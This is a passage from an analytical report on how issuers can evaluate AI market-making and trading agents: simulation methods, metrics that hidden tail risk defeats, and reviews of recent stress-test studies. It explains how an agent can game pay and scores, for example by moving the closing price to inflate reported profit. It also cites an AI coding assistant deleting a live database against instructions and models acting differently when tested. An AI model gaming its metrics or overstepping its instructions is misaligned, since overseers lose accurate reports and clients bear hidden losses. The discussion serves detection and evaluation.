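By contrast, a replay overstates the results of an agent that sells. Suppose the agent sells all 5 million of its tokens in the first minute, when the recorded price is $0.98. The replay credits it with $4.9 million, and it ends the crash with $9.9 million. But if six market makers were each bidding for $100,000 of tokens, it could have sold only $600,000 worth near that price. Selling all its tokens in the real market would have made the crash worse and earned far less. A developer who trains or selects agents on replays will therefore tend to favour those that sell early and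 in large amounts, which issuers especially want to avoid in a crash.

Replay is more reliable for small trades, since an order for $500 hardly moves the price. It can also show whether the agent's program can handle the speed and disorder of a real crash, and whether a recorded price fall triggers the switch that turns the agent off. That shutdown depends on what the agent sees before it acts, and the recording is accurate up to that moment.

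### Simulated traders who react

Balch and colleagues compare replay with interactive simulation, in which simulated traders respond to the current price and to one another. When the agent buys, the price can rise and the other traders can change their plans. The researchers used such a simulator to measure how far orders of different sizes move the price.

In the Flash Crash, for example, an agent's own trades would have added to the trading volume and so led the mutual fund company's algorithm to sell more. A replay omits these extra sales, but an interactive simulation can produce them by including a copy of the algorithm.

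A simulation can also test several copies of the agent together. The tester might first put one copy among five different market makers, then run the same crash with six copies. If the copies share a mistake that makes them all stop quoting, the price will fall further in the second run.

But the tester has to decide how the simulated traders behave, and Balch and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the resulting market is realistic. The traders' behavior can determine which agent wins. Suppose the tester programs half of the traders to buy once the price has fallen 30%. The price recovers, and the agent that keeps quoting beats the one that leaves. If those traders instead sell whatever has been falling, the price stays down and leaving looks better. *Architecture of Automated Crypto-Finance Agent* (2021), which proposes using both methods, adds that a simulation may leave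 out real traders whose strategies its designers didn't anticipate.

Matching the simulation to a past crash is of limited help, because many different populations of simulated traders could reproduce the Flash Crash but produce different outcomes when one more firm keeps buying. The tester can at least run the agent against several populations that fit the records. If the agent keeps quoting up to its loss limit in all of them, the result doesn't depend on a single guess about other traders. The issuer shouldn't use the simulation to choose between two agents if which one does better depends on the population.

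Testers can check part of the simulator with small live trades, much as flight tests are used to check aircraft simulators. The agent could buy $10,000 of the token on an ordinary day, and the tester could compare the real price movement with the simulated one. This won't show how far a $2 million purchase would move the price when most other buyers have gone.

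## How can an agent score well and still hide a disaster?

An agent can look excellent for years if the disaster it risks hasn't happened yet. Suppose one runs a $10 million account with a strategy that earns 1% a month with 99% probability and otherwise loses everything. After a month, each dollar is worth on average

0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9999,

so the expected return is about zero. But the chance of getting through five years without a loss is

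0.99^60 ≈ 55%,

and by then the account has grown to $18.2 million.

This agent passes almost any test until it fails. It has no losing months before then, so it never comes near a 15% loss limit. It also beats its peers. Suppose an honest rival earns an average of 0.5% a month, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Over five years the agent's monthly returns add up to 60 points, and the rival has less than a 3% chance of matching that. Sixty months without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5% a month. Absolute and comparative standards can therefore both miss hidden tail risk until the money is lost.

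If 100 issuers each hired such an agent and the agents failed independently, about 55 would have a perfect record after five years. A ranking of surviving firms would leave out the other 45.

### How to imitate skill

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, proved that managers with no special information or ability can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior investment performance. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), explains how. The manager sells options that pay out only if something unlikely happens, such as a sharp fall in a share index. Like an insurer, the manager collects the premiums now and usually never has to pay a claim.

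Suppose a manager with a $10 million account wants to report a gain of 1%. The manager sells 10.1 million options, each of which pays its buyer $1 if the index ends the day below a certain level. The manager chooses a level at which each option sells for about 0.99 cents, so the sale brings in $100,000. The account now holds $10.1 million, exactly enough to pay every claim. It will be up 1% unless the index ends the day below the level, in which case the payouts will empty it.

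To multiply the account by x, the manager picks options that cost 1 − 1/x dollars each. In Foster and Young's model, the chance of a payout is no higher than that price, so the account survives with a probability of at least 1/x. Over T periods, the manager can copy any series of returns that never falls below the benchmark, with a probability of at least

1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

For 1% a month over five years, this comes to 55%, as in the opening example. The manager needs to know only what returns a skilled rival earns, not how it earns them.

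The proof assumes that the manager can sell options at the prices a standard formula gives. A market maker in a small token may have no options to sell, but it could produce a similar record by buying more each time the price falls. It would make a small profit whenever the price bounces back and take a huge loss when it doesn't. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a paper in the *Journal of Finance*, also describes very rare, large losses as a good way to disguise luck as skill.

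Foster and Young add that it makes little difference to investors whether such a manager is a con artist or has just been lucky. An AI agent needn't intend to deceive anyone either. If the past data contain no disaster, a developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best returns could easily choose one that takes this kind of risk.

### Paying later and charging for failure

Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits above a benchmark. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that appears to beat a safe return of 5% by 10% a year for ten years. A skilled manager would earn more than $80 million in fees, while an unskilled imitator who adds no value can expect to earn more than $40 million.

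Even if investors hold back the 20% bonus until the end of the ten years, the imitator can still expect about $41 million in total. The fund has a 38.6% chance of lasting that long, and the bonus is $43.3 million if it does, so the bonus has an expected value of about $16.7 million. (The working paper gives $43.3 million as the expected value, but its own formula gives that amount only if the fund survives.) The yearly 2% fees add about $24 million on average. The imitator loses the bonus if the fund fails, but if it survives, the bonus is larger because the fake returns have compounded in the meantime.

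Two other common contract terms don't help either. A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, has no effect on a fund that grows every period until it collapses. Making managers invest in their own fund costs the imitator nothing on average, because the stake has the same expected value as one in the benchmark. Managers can also offset the stake with trades elsewhere. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* concludes that restrictions on trading are essential because managers can otherwise undo the incentives in their fees.

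A penalty is the most promising of these terms. Suppose the agent in the opening example receives 20% of the profit after five years, or $1.63 million, but must first put down a deposit D that it forfeits if the account collapses. The imitator breaks even when

0.55 × $1.63 million = 0.45 × D,

which gives a deposit of about $2 million. A larger one would keep the imitator away. But an agent that could reliably earn 1% a month could invest the $2 million itself and make the same $1.63 million without a client. Any deposit that deters the unskilled agent therefore deters the skilled one too.

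This argument relies on the skilled agent earning the same return on its own money. A market maker that needs the issuer's tokens or special terms from an exchange may not be able to do that. If it could earn only half as much alone, a deposit between $2 million and $4 million would deter the imitator but not the skilled agent. Requiring capital at risk may therefore work better in market making than in fund management.

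The calculation also assumes that the imitator cares only about its average result. Many firms would be more cautious with $2 million of their own money. Foster and Young reply that a cautious manager can run several funds whose strategies fail independently. A market maker would find this harder if all its strategies failed in the same crash.

### Inspecting the account

According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, postponing bonuses and clawing them back won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. An issuer that sees 10.1 million options in the account can find the hidden loss before any crash by calculating what a 40% fall would do to the account.

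A month-end statement isn't enough, though. The imitator has to sell options only once per reporting period, and they can expire the same day, so the account holds only ordinary assets by the end of the month. The issuer needs the full list of trades or continuous access to the account. It could also ban options, but Foster and Young note that a manager can disguise the strategy, for example by building the same payoff from other trades.

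Inspecting positions also doesn't reveal an agent that buys more each time the price falls, because on a calm day that agent holds nothing unusual. The risk comes from how the agent will trade when the price falls, so the issuer also has to inspect its strategy or test the agent in simulated crashes.

Market makers have good reasons to keep their strategies secret. An outside inspector could protect that secrecy by reporting only the size of the worst simulated loss. Skilled firms should be willing to accept this inspection, since a good record alone can't distinguish them from imitators.

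### A manipulation-proof measure

Some performance measures make the imitator look even better than its returns do. The Sharpe ratio, which investors widely use, divides a fund's average return above the safe rate by the standard deviation of its returns. Until the imitator fails, its returns don't vary, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that managers can game many popular measures, and worked out what a measure they can't game must look like. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives their formula as

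Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ average of ((1 + r_t)/(1 + r_ft))^(1 − ρ) ],

where r_t is the fund's return in period t, r_ft is the safe return and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ represents how much the investor dislikes risk, and researchers usually set it between 2 and 4. The result is an annual rate. An investor with that dislike of risk would value the fund's returns as much as a certain return of Θ above the safe rate.

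If ρ is 3, the formula raises each month's growth to the power −2. A gain of 1% contributes 1.01^(−2), or 0.98, to the average, while a loss of 90% contributes 0.1^(−2), or 100, so one terrible month outweighs all the others. With a safe rate of zero, the scores are:

| Record over 60 months | Score per year |
|---|---|
| 1% every month | 11.9% |
| Honest rival (average 0.5%, standard deviation 2 points) | About 5.3% |
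| 1% in 59 months, a 90% loss in the other | −580% |
| 1% in 59 months, a total loss in the other | Minus infinity |

"Manipulation-proof" means that a manager without special information can't raise the *expected* score by departing from the benchmark. The measure passes that test here, because the imitator's expected score includes the possible total loss and is minus infinity. But an issuer sees only one record, and 55% of the time it will be the one in the first row, where the score leaves out the loss because it hasn't happened.

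*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that the measure does penalize tail risk. However, the paper uses a statistical method to control how much tail risk the returns contain, which an issuer with only a flawless record cannot do. The issuer could instead add an artificial month to the record by revaluing the agent's actual positions after a hypothetical 40% fall. That one month would lower the options seller's score to minus infinity, but the issuer would again need to see the positions.

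Foster and Young show that managers can game every pay scheme, but they point out that there are measures nobody can game. One reason for the difference is that a score can fall without limit, while an agent can't lose more than it owns.

Very smooth returns can at least be a warning sign. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio" that Brown and colleagues derived from the measure, which is approximately

2 × average excess return ÷ variance + 1.

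Of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a ratio above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those 34. The imitator's ratio is infinite, so a threshold of 150 would catch it, but it could get below the threshold by adding random gains and losses with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points a month. An honest market maker that earns 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 0.5 points has a ratio of about 400, so a high ratio is a reason to inspect an agent but not to fire it.

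### Grading only the crashes

An issuer that no longer trusts calm months might decide to ignore them and grade its agent only on crashes. This leads to the opposite error, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate with a simulation. Each of their 10,000 outcomes is the sum of something a good forecaster can know and something nobody can. One forecaster predicts the knowable part exactly. Another always predicts zero, the long-run average. The third, the extremist, takes the first forecaster's prediction and adds 2.5 to it every time. Their average squared errors are:

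| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all that anyone can know | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Extreme outcomes mostly come from factors that nobody can know in advance, so even the best forecast is usually too low. When the outcome is 2, the best forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. This problem disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, but market crashes are hard to predict.

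Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeals.

For a market maker, always predicting a crash means always quoting a wide spread. Suppose one agent always quotes a 4% spread, while another quotes 0.5% and widens its spread when it sees trouble. On one day every two years the market crashes, and the always-wide agent loses $100,000 while the other loses $500,000. On each of the other 729 days, the tighter quotes are worth $1,000 more to the issuer. If the issuer counts only the crash, the always-wide agent looks $400,000 better, even though the other agent is worth $329,000 more over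 the full two years.

This error can affect both kinds of standard, since an issuer can apply either a loss limit or a ranking to crash days alone. Inspecting positions doesn't help, because the wide-quoting agent's positions contain no hidden risk. Holding back its pay or demanding a deposit may even make things worse, because an agent that hardly trades is unlikely to forfeit either. A spread limit on ordinary days, or a score that includes those days, would catch the wide-quoting agent.

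### Weighting extremes without selecting them

Other ways of choosing which days to grade don't solve the problem. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) uses the example of a hypothetical weather agency that compares two rainfall forecasters, A and B, on hours of heavy rain, meaning at least 20 mm. If the agency grades only hours when heavy rain fell, B should always forecast heavy rain. If it also grades hours when either forecaster predicted heavy rain, B can forecast 20 mm whenever it expects 20 mm to score better than A's forecast. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, A can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. A market maker that can itself declare a stress event has the same opportunity.

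The solution is to grade every day but give more weight to extremes. Suppose the price falls by more than 20% on one day in 100. An honest forecaster says every day that the chance is 1%, and an alarmist says it is 90%. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a crash as 1 and no crash as 0:

| | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Crash days only | 0.98 | 0.01 |
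| All days | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Lower is better, so the alarmist wins on crash days and loses badly overall. The threshold-weighted score that Lerch and colleagues recommend adds up such errors for every possible threshold z:

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) can be larger for extreme thresholds, but it doesn't depend on what happened, so a false alarm on a calm day still counts. With all the weight on the highest 5% of the range, the best forecaster in the simulation scores 0.018, the one who always predicts the average scores 0.019, and the extremist scores 0.575.

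Giving extreme observations more weight in a score can't make up for a lack of crashes in the data. In tests with about five extreme observations, Lerch and colleagues found that an ordinary score over all the data was often at least as good as a weighted one at identifying the better forecast.

They also saw no obvious way to do this for forecasts that consist of a single number. Taggart found one, which splits the squared error into a part for ordinary values and a part for extreme ones. Suppose a price fall is extreme if it exceeds 20%. The extreme part is zero when both the forecast and the actual fall are below 20%. A forecast of 5% before a fall of 30% gets a penalty of 100, and a forecast of 30% before a fall of 5% gets a penalty of 400. Because the false alarm is penalized more, a forecaster can't score well by predicting a crash every day.

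An issuer can apply the same idea to market makers, even though they act rather than forecast. It can count every day and set in advance the weight of a dollar lost in a crash relative to a dollar of value on an ordinary day. In the example with the two spreads, the agent that always quotes wide wins only if that weight is above about 1.8. Leaving out the ordinary days is the same as making the weight infinite. The issuer can still pay extra for quoting in stressed hours, as long as the other hours also count.

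### Prices the agent can move

An agent can also improve its score by changing the price the principal uses to measure its performance. *Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2020) studies a client who needs a large amount of an asset and agrees to buy it from a dealer at a price not yet known. The dealer first buys the asset in the market, and each purchase pushes up the price. The client can't see these trades.

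Suppose the dealer has two hours to buy 10 million tokens. In each hour, the price is $1.00 plus one cent for every million tokens the dealer buys in that hour, and other traders exchange 20 million tokens. The contract can use either the closing price, which is the price in the second hour, or the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which weights each hour's price by the amount traded in that hour.

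| Dealer's purchases | Dealer's cost | Client pays at the closing price | Client pays at VWAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million in each hour | $10.500 million | $10.500 million | $10.500 million |
| 2.5 million, then 7.5 million | $10.625 million | $10.750 million | $10.525 million |

With a closing-price contract, the dealer makes $125,000 by buying late, which traders call banging the close. The client pays $250,000 more, half of which is wasted on higher trading costs. With a VWAP contract, buying late loses the dealer $100,000, so the dealer does best by spreading its purchases evenly.

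Baldauf and colleagues prove that closing-price contracts are almost never the best choice for the client. VWAP contracts are best if the dealer's effect on the price is temporary and the dealer can predict trading volumes. The dealer can't manipulate a fixed price agreed in advance, but bears the risk of every later price movement, and a cautious dealer will charge for that.

The oil company Cairn Energy had a contract much like the closing-price one. HSBC agreed to exchange Cairn's $3.5 billion for pounds at "the fix", a daily benchmark then calculated from prices in a one-minute window. Cairn alleged that HSBC manipulated the fix by trading heavily while it was being set. The published version of *Principal Trading Arrangements* cites a 2018 US Department of Justice announcement that HSBC had agreed to pay more than $100 million to resolve fraud charges. In 2015, the fix's administrator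 widened the window to five minutes, apparently because of concerns about this kind of manipulation.

VWAP protects the client less in a crash. It works because other people's trades dilute the dealer's effect on the average. In the example, others account for 80% of the volume, so the dealer bears 80% of the extra cost of trading badly. If they accounted for only 10%, the dealer would bear 10% and the client would pay the rest.

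A market maker can use the same trick on its own results. Suppose the issuer values the agent's 5 million tokens at the last price of the month, and the agent raises that price from $1.00 to $1.01 with a few purchases in the final minute. Its reported profit rises by $50,000, which could be enough to meet a fixed target. Its result compared with holding 5 million tokens doesn't change, because those tokens also gain $50,000. But if the agent owns 7.5 million tokens, it gains $25,000 more than the 5 million tokens do, so the trick can improve its result against both a fixed target and a comparison with holding.

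A list of the agent's trades would show the late purchases, but a list of its positions would show only some extra tokens. Delaying the agent's pay helps only if the issuer also waits to set the token price used to calculate it. If the issuer uses the average price over the following week, a rise that lasts a few minutes will add almost nothing to the agent's pay.

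## How do AI trading agents perform in tests of stress?

An issuer that can't rely on an agent's record can test the agent under artificial stress before hiring it. Researchers have begun to publish such tests of AI agents, but only one of five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested market makers. The other four tested agents that predict prices or trade for profit. An issuer can't use those four studies to decide which agent to hire, but they show how such agents fail and how a test can miss the failure.

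### Twelve models and manipulated prices

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on six crypto trading tasks that used historical prices. The researchers then altered the prices in three ways: they added random noise, combined noise with changed trends and false breakouts (moves out of the usual range that don't last), and planted false signals aimed at common trading strategies. Each model's score out of 100 combined its return, its Sharpe ratio, its share of winning trades and the largest fall in its account.

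| Model | Original prices | Noise | Changed trends | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, including Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8–47.2 | 45.8–46.7 | 46.9–47.3 | 47.2–49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Seven models scored almost the same however the researchers changed the prices. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models looked robust only because they hardly traded or just bought and held.

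Gemma3-27B kept only 55% of its original score when the researchers added noise, while each of the seven kept at least 96%. It still scored slightly higher than all seven on the same noisy prices, but a principal who looked only at how far each score fell would reject it. A principal therefore needs to compare an agent both with its own results in calm conditions and with other agents under the same stress.

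The problem is worse for a market maker. An agent that never quotes behaves the same in a crash as on a quiet day, so it would get a perfect score for steadiness. An issuer should check that an agent is useful in calm conditions before giving it any credit for not changing in a crash.

Some of Gemma's drop could be chance, so I wouldn't read much into its exact size. Each model ran only once, and Gemma's score recovered to 55.2 on the false signals, the condition the researchers meant to be hardest.

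Yuan and colleagues also let one model, Qwen3-32B, reason at length before answering. Its score for finding financial facts rose by 26 points, but its crypto trading score rose by only 0.3. Qwen3-32B was one of the seven inactive models, so we can't tell from this result whether longer reasoning would help a model that trades.

In a separate set of tasks on options, the models scored between 80 and 93 for calculating an option's possible profits and losses, but only between 18 and 53 for calculating how its value responds to changes in factors such as the asset's price and volatility, even though they had a pricing tool for this. A market maker that hedges with options needs those figures, and errors in them can leave it exposed to losses it believes it has hedged.

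The researchers also asked three AI models to grade the same set of answers from GPT-5.2. The grades for finding facts ranged from 49 to 78, depending on the grader, but the crypto scores differed by only 0.3 points because a formula calculated them from the trades.

### Twenty-one stress cases

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. In *StableEval Arena*, Wan, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI agents could predict when a stablecoin would drift from its fixed value. In each of 507 cases, an agent received 30 days of hourly market data on one of three coins and had to predict whether the next week would be stable, worrying or stressed. A week counted as stressed if, for example, the price ended any hour at least 1% away from a dollar. There were 441 stable cases, 45 worrying and 21 stressed.

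| Method | Correct answers | Stress cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "stable" | 87% | 0 of 21 |
| Simple statistical model | 64% | 8 of 21 |
| Assume that recent conditions will continue | 67% | 7 of 21 |
| The two AI systems that caught most | 39% and 41% | 2 of 21 |
| The other four AI systems | 35–47% | 1 of 21 |

Together, the six AI systems caught only two different stress cases, and none predicted any of the three episodes in which a coin stayed at least 1% off for three hours or more. But every system answered every case in the required format, so a principal that monitored only whether its agent was running and producing valid output would have seen no failures.

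Overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance on rare events. The program in the first row of the table always answers "stable", so it is useless as an alarm, yet it has the highest accuracy in the table.

The systems differed in how they organised memory, tools and workflow, but all six ran on the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B. As with the six market makers built on one model, comparing the systems only with one another would have hidden their shared failure. That failure is visible in the count of missed cases, and the simple statistical model's results show that at least some of those cases were predictable.

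The simple statistical model's advantage is fragile, however. Wan and colleagues also ran every method on a smaller set of 120 cases with the same 21 stress cases, and there the model caught none of them. The rule that recent conditions will continue caught seven of them in both sets, so it is the better comparison.

Asking the AI systems to check their own work helped a little. On the smaller set, the best result rose from two stress cases to three, but the cost of running one of the systems nearly tripled. Wan and colleagues think the data is part of the difficulty, because a month of prices shows little about a coin's reserves or how easily holders can redeem it. Qwen2.5-72B is also now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

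A market maker needs to recognise a crash within minutes of its start, which is a different skill from predicting stress a week ahead. An agent that can't predict stress that early could still work as a market maker, but an issuer shouldn't accept a contract clause that relies on the agent for advance warning.

### A cautious program in 120 invented markets

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes a much larger stress test, though the agent was a scripted program, not a language model. The program followed recent price trends and simulated news, and risk limits capped the size of its positions. Xue generated 120 artificial markets, ranging from calm to crisis-level volatility, some with sudden jumps. In each market, the program competed against a reference strategy that bought equal amounts of the assets and held them. Both faced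 the same trading costs and delays.

| Program compared with holding | All 120 markets | 30 markets with crisis volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in return | +15.3 points | +4.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 12.2 to 18.4 | −4.6 to 14.4 |
| Markets in which the program earned more | 84% | 60% |
| Largest fall in the account | 24.3 points smaller | 19.9 points smaller |

The program clearly earned more than holding on average, but in the crisis markets the difference could easily be luck. Its losses along the way were much smaller in both groups. An issuer that read only the overall result would expect the program to earn more in a crisis too, although the evidence for that is weakest there.

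The smaller losses in these markets came mostly from the program's trading signals, not its risk limits. When Xue removed the limits, the largest fall grew by only 1.5 points on average, and the return rose by 4.5 points. A separate test found that trend-following alone produced nearly all of the program's return. Invented markets may simply suit a program that follows trends.

Results were weaker on real prices. Xue ran the same kind of program on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026. It returned 13.6%, slightly less than the 14.3% from holding the assets, but its largest fall was 37% instead of 63%. The risk limits mattered more in this test, since the largest fall without them was 51%.

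The smaller fall may reflect caution rather than skill. An investor who keeps half the money in cash will also lose about half as much in a crash. To separate skill from caution, the reference strategy should hold the program's average amount of each asset. The rebalancing strategy for pools matches holdings in a similar way at every moment.

Xue also tested newer language models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions about a portfolio of 51 US shares. A model would give a plausible reason for buying each company's shares without accounting for the tendency of several of them to rise and fall together, which the paper calls a correlation blind spot. The risk limits then had to cut the model's positions. One week of trading is not a direct test of how the models handle crashes, but this blind spot would matter most in a general crash.

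In another part of the study, false risk reports made some models too cautious. An issuer could test for this by sending its agent a false alarm on a quiet day and checking whether it stops quoting.

### Market makers trained against an adversary

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) tested market makers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good results. They first trained an adversary that doesn't trade but controls how volatile the price is and how often customers arrive. It was rewarded for hurting a simple market maker that followed fixed rules. They then trained agent A in the markets that the adversary created, and trained a second agent, B1, by having it compete with A in a market without the adversary.

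The average profits, in the simulator's own units, were:

| | Agent A, trained against the adversary | Agent B1, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in an ordinary market | 506 | 437 |
| Alone in the adversary's market | 626 | 539 |
| Competing with each other in an ordinary market | 193 | 275 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the second row that direct training against an adversary works better than indirect exposure. But Agent A earned 16% more than B1 in both the adversary's market and the ordinary one, so its advantage wasn't specific to stress.

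Agent A's wider spread is a simpler explanation for its advantage. A quoted about 2.5 units from the market price, while B1 quoted 2.1 units away. An agent that is alone in this simulator gets nearly every customer whatever it charges, so a wider spread earns more. When the two competed, B1 won 63% of the trades with its tighter quotes and made more money than A. A also isn't a clean comparison for B1, because B1 learned by trading against it.

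Both agents earned about 23% or 24% more in the adversary's market than in the ordinary one, so it wasn't very hostile to either of them. The simulator also splits customers almost evenly between buyers and sellers at all times, so it can't produce the flood of sellers that makes a crash dangerous for a market maker. Its price doesn't jump, and the agents' trades don't move it. I'd therefore treat this as a test of changing volatility without crashes.

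The study is more informative about competition. The researchers trained another agent, B2, only to reduce A's profit. B2 quoted so tightly that it took 84% of the trades and earned 261 to A's 81, and the average spread narrowed from 4.96 (when A was alone) to 4.01. Rewarding an agent only for reducing its rival's profit can therefore help customers, at least in a calm market. When two copies of B1 traded side by side, they quoted almost identical prices 47% of the time by the paper's measure, while pairs of different agents never did. This is a small demonstration, in a very simple market, that copies of one AI agent behave less independently than their number suggests.

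### Following the rules and losing money

Hygentra, which offers AI trading agents to retail investors and brokers, published a test of its own product in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyses 2,627 trades, mostly in crypto, that four agents completed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. Of these, 2,144 were simulated at live market prices and 483 were real orders. The agents bet on prices rising or falling, so they weren't market makers.

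For each trade, an agent declared a stop, the price at which it would exit at a loss. The main absolute standard was whether losses stayed within these stops.

| Agent | Trades | Share of losses, by size, within the declared stops | Average result per trade, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 178 | 99.6% | +0.836% |
| Agent-4 | 593 | 99.1% | +0.062% |
| Agent-3 | 349 | 98.1% | +0.028% |
| Agent-1 | 1,507 | 95.7% | −0.043% |

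All four agents followed this rule closely, and none set wider stops after losing. Agent-1 still lost money. Its average win was 1.24 times its average loss, so it needed to win

1 ÷ (1 + 1.24) = 44.6%

of its trades to break even, and it won 42.5%. It also had the loosest control of its losses, but that isn't why it failed. Naja and colleagues recalculated its results as if every loss had stopped exactly at the declared limit, and it would still have lost 0.023% per trade. An agent can follow every rule about how much to lose and still have a strategy that loses.

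It isn't entirely clear how much the test measured the AI model's own discipline. The model chose the asset, direction, stop and target, but separate software carried out the trades. When a loss ended at the stop, that was mainly because the software worked. This is reassuring for a customer, who needs the whole system to work, but it is weaker evidence about the model.

The company deserves credit for publishing its exceptions, some of which matter more than the headline:

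- From 13 to 25 August, a configuration setting during a move to new infrastructure switched off the software that carries out stops and targets. Bitcoin rose by 7.1% on 19 August and by 7.3% on 21 August, its two largest daily moves after the agents began trading.
- In one of 24 runs, Agent-2 held more than its maximum of five positions for 28 days, and reached seven. It was the most profitable agent.
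- Outside events, corrections to the records or the end of a run closed 12.3% of the trades, instead of the agents' own rules.
- The agents made 165 trades in two crypto assets, XRP and LTC, that weren't on their declared list. None of the five tests of rule-following covered this.

The outage is the most important of these. It lasted 13 of the 38 days on which the agents placed real orders, and it removed the main safety control just when the market moved most. It also made Agent-3's record look better. The 323 trades that ended under Agent-3's own rules averaged a tiny loss, and its whole profit came from 26 trades that something else closed, mostly during the outage.

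The records also lack the position size for about 89% of trades. To check whether the agents became reckless after a loss, Naja and colleagues compared how far away the agents set their stops and how often they traded. But an agent could double its stake after every loss and keep its stop at the same distance, so the test can't rule out this behaviour without the position sizes.

The period's one substantial market fall was a 29% drop in Bitcoin between 10 May and 30 June. Real orders began on 21 July, so the agents went through the entire fall in simulation, where a stop order can fill close to the displayed price even if many other traders would have been trying to sell at the same moment. The fall was also slow, taking seven weeks, so the company's results are weak evidence of how its agents would cope with a 40% fall in two hours.

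### What average accuracy leaves out

A high average score can hide both which cases an agent fails and how badly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The researchers, at Princeton University, divide them into four groups:

- Consistency has four measures. They cover whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, whether they use the same mix of actions, whether they take those actions in the same order, and whether they use similar amounts of time and money.
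- Robustness has three. They cover how much accuracy the agent keeps when its tools fail, when data or tools change format, and when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability has three. They cover whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails, and how large its errors of confidence are overall.
- Safety has two. They cover whether the agent stays within its constraints and how severe its failures are.

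The team tested 14 models on two general sets of tasks, neither of which simulates a market crash. Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but reliability improved only modestly.

Suppose an issuer runs two agents through each of ten simulated crashes five times. Agent A always succeeds in eight crashes and always fails in the two where an exchange halts. Agent B fails one of its five runs in every crash. Both succeed in 80% of runs, but A gets the top score of 1 for consistent outcomes and B gets 0, because an agent earns credit for a crash only if all five runs have the same outcome. The issuer can use A and hire a second market maker to cover exchange halts, but it can't plan around B's failures this way because they happen in every crash.

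Agents with the same success rate can differ in how severe their failures are. If A and B both succeed in 80% of runs, but each of A's failures costs $20,000 and each of B's costs $5 million, A loses an average of $4,000 per run and B loses $1 million. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real severe failure from July 2025, when Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make changes.

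Consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. An agent that stops quoting at the first sign of trouble every time is perfectly consistent, much like the seven models in TraderBench. Consistency measures are useful alongside a measure of whether the agent does its job, and they require running each model more than once.

### How much stress did the tests contain?

The studies use different standards, and most contain few stress events or none that resemble a market crash.

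| Study | Standard | Stress events |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Comparative: other models, and the same model on unaltered prices | Three kinds of altered prices, with no count of crashes |
| Wan and colleagues | Absolute (share of stress cases caught) and comparative (simple forecasting rules) | 21, of which 3 were sustained |
| Xue | Comparative: buying and holding | 30 simulated markets with crisis volatility |
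| Wang and colleagues | Comparative: another trained agent | One adversarial setting, with no crashes |
| Naja and colleagues | Mostly absolute: the agents' own declared rules | One fall of 29% |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Absolute scores, with robustness measured against the agent's own normal accuracy | No market crashes |

Even these counts overstate the evidence. The 507 stablecoin cases cover three coins over the same 169 weeks, and trouble in one coin can spread to the others, so the 21 stress cases could come from as few as seven bad weeks. Xue's 30 crisis markets all come from one generator, so any unrealistic pattern in its prices may appear in all 30. Hygentra's test covers a single market fall, which puts almost no limit on how often an agent might fail in future ones.

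More simulated crashes would provide a larger sample, and would be especially useful if the other simulated traders reacted to the agent. But some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a long series of passes is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in a real crash.

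## How should fixed rules and comparisons be combined?

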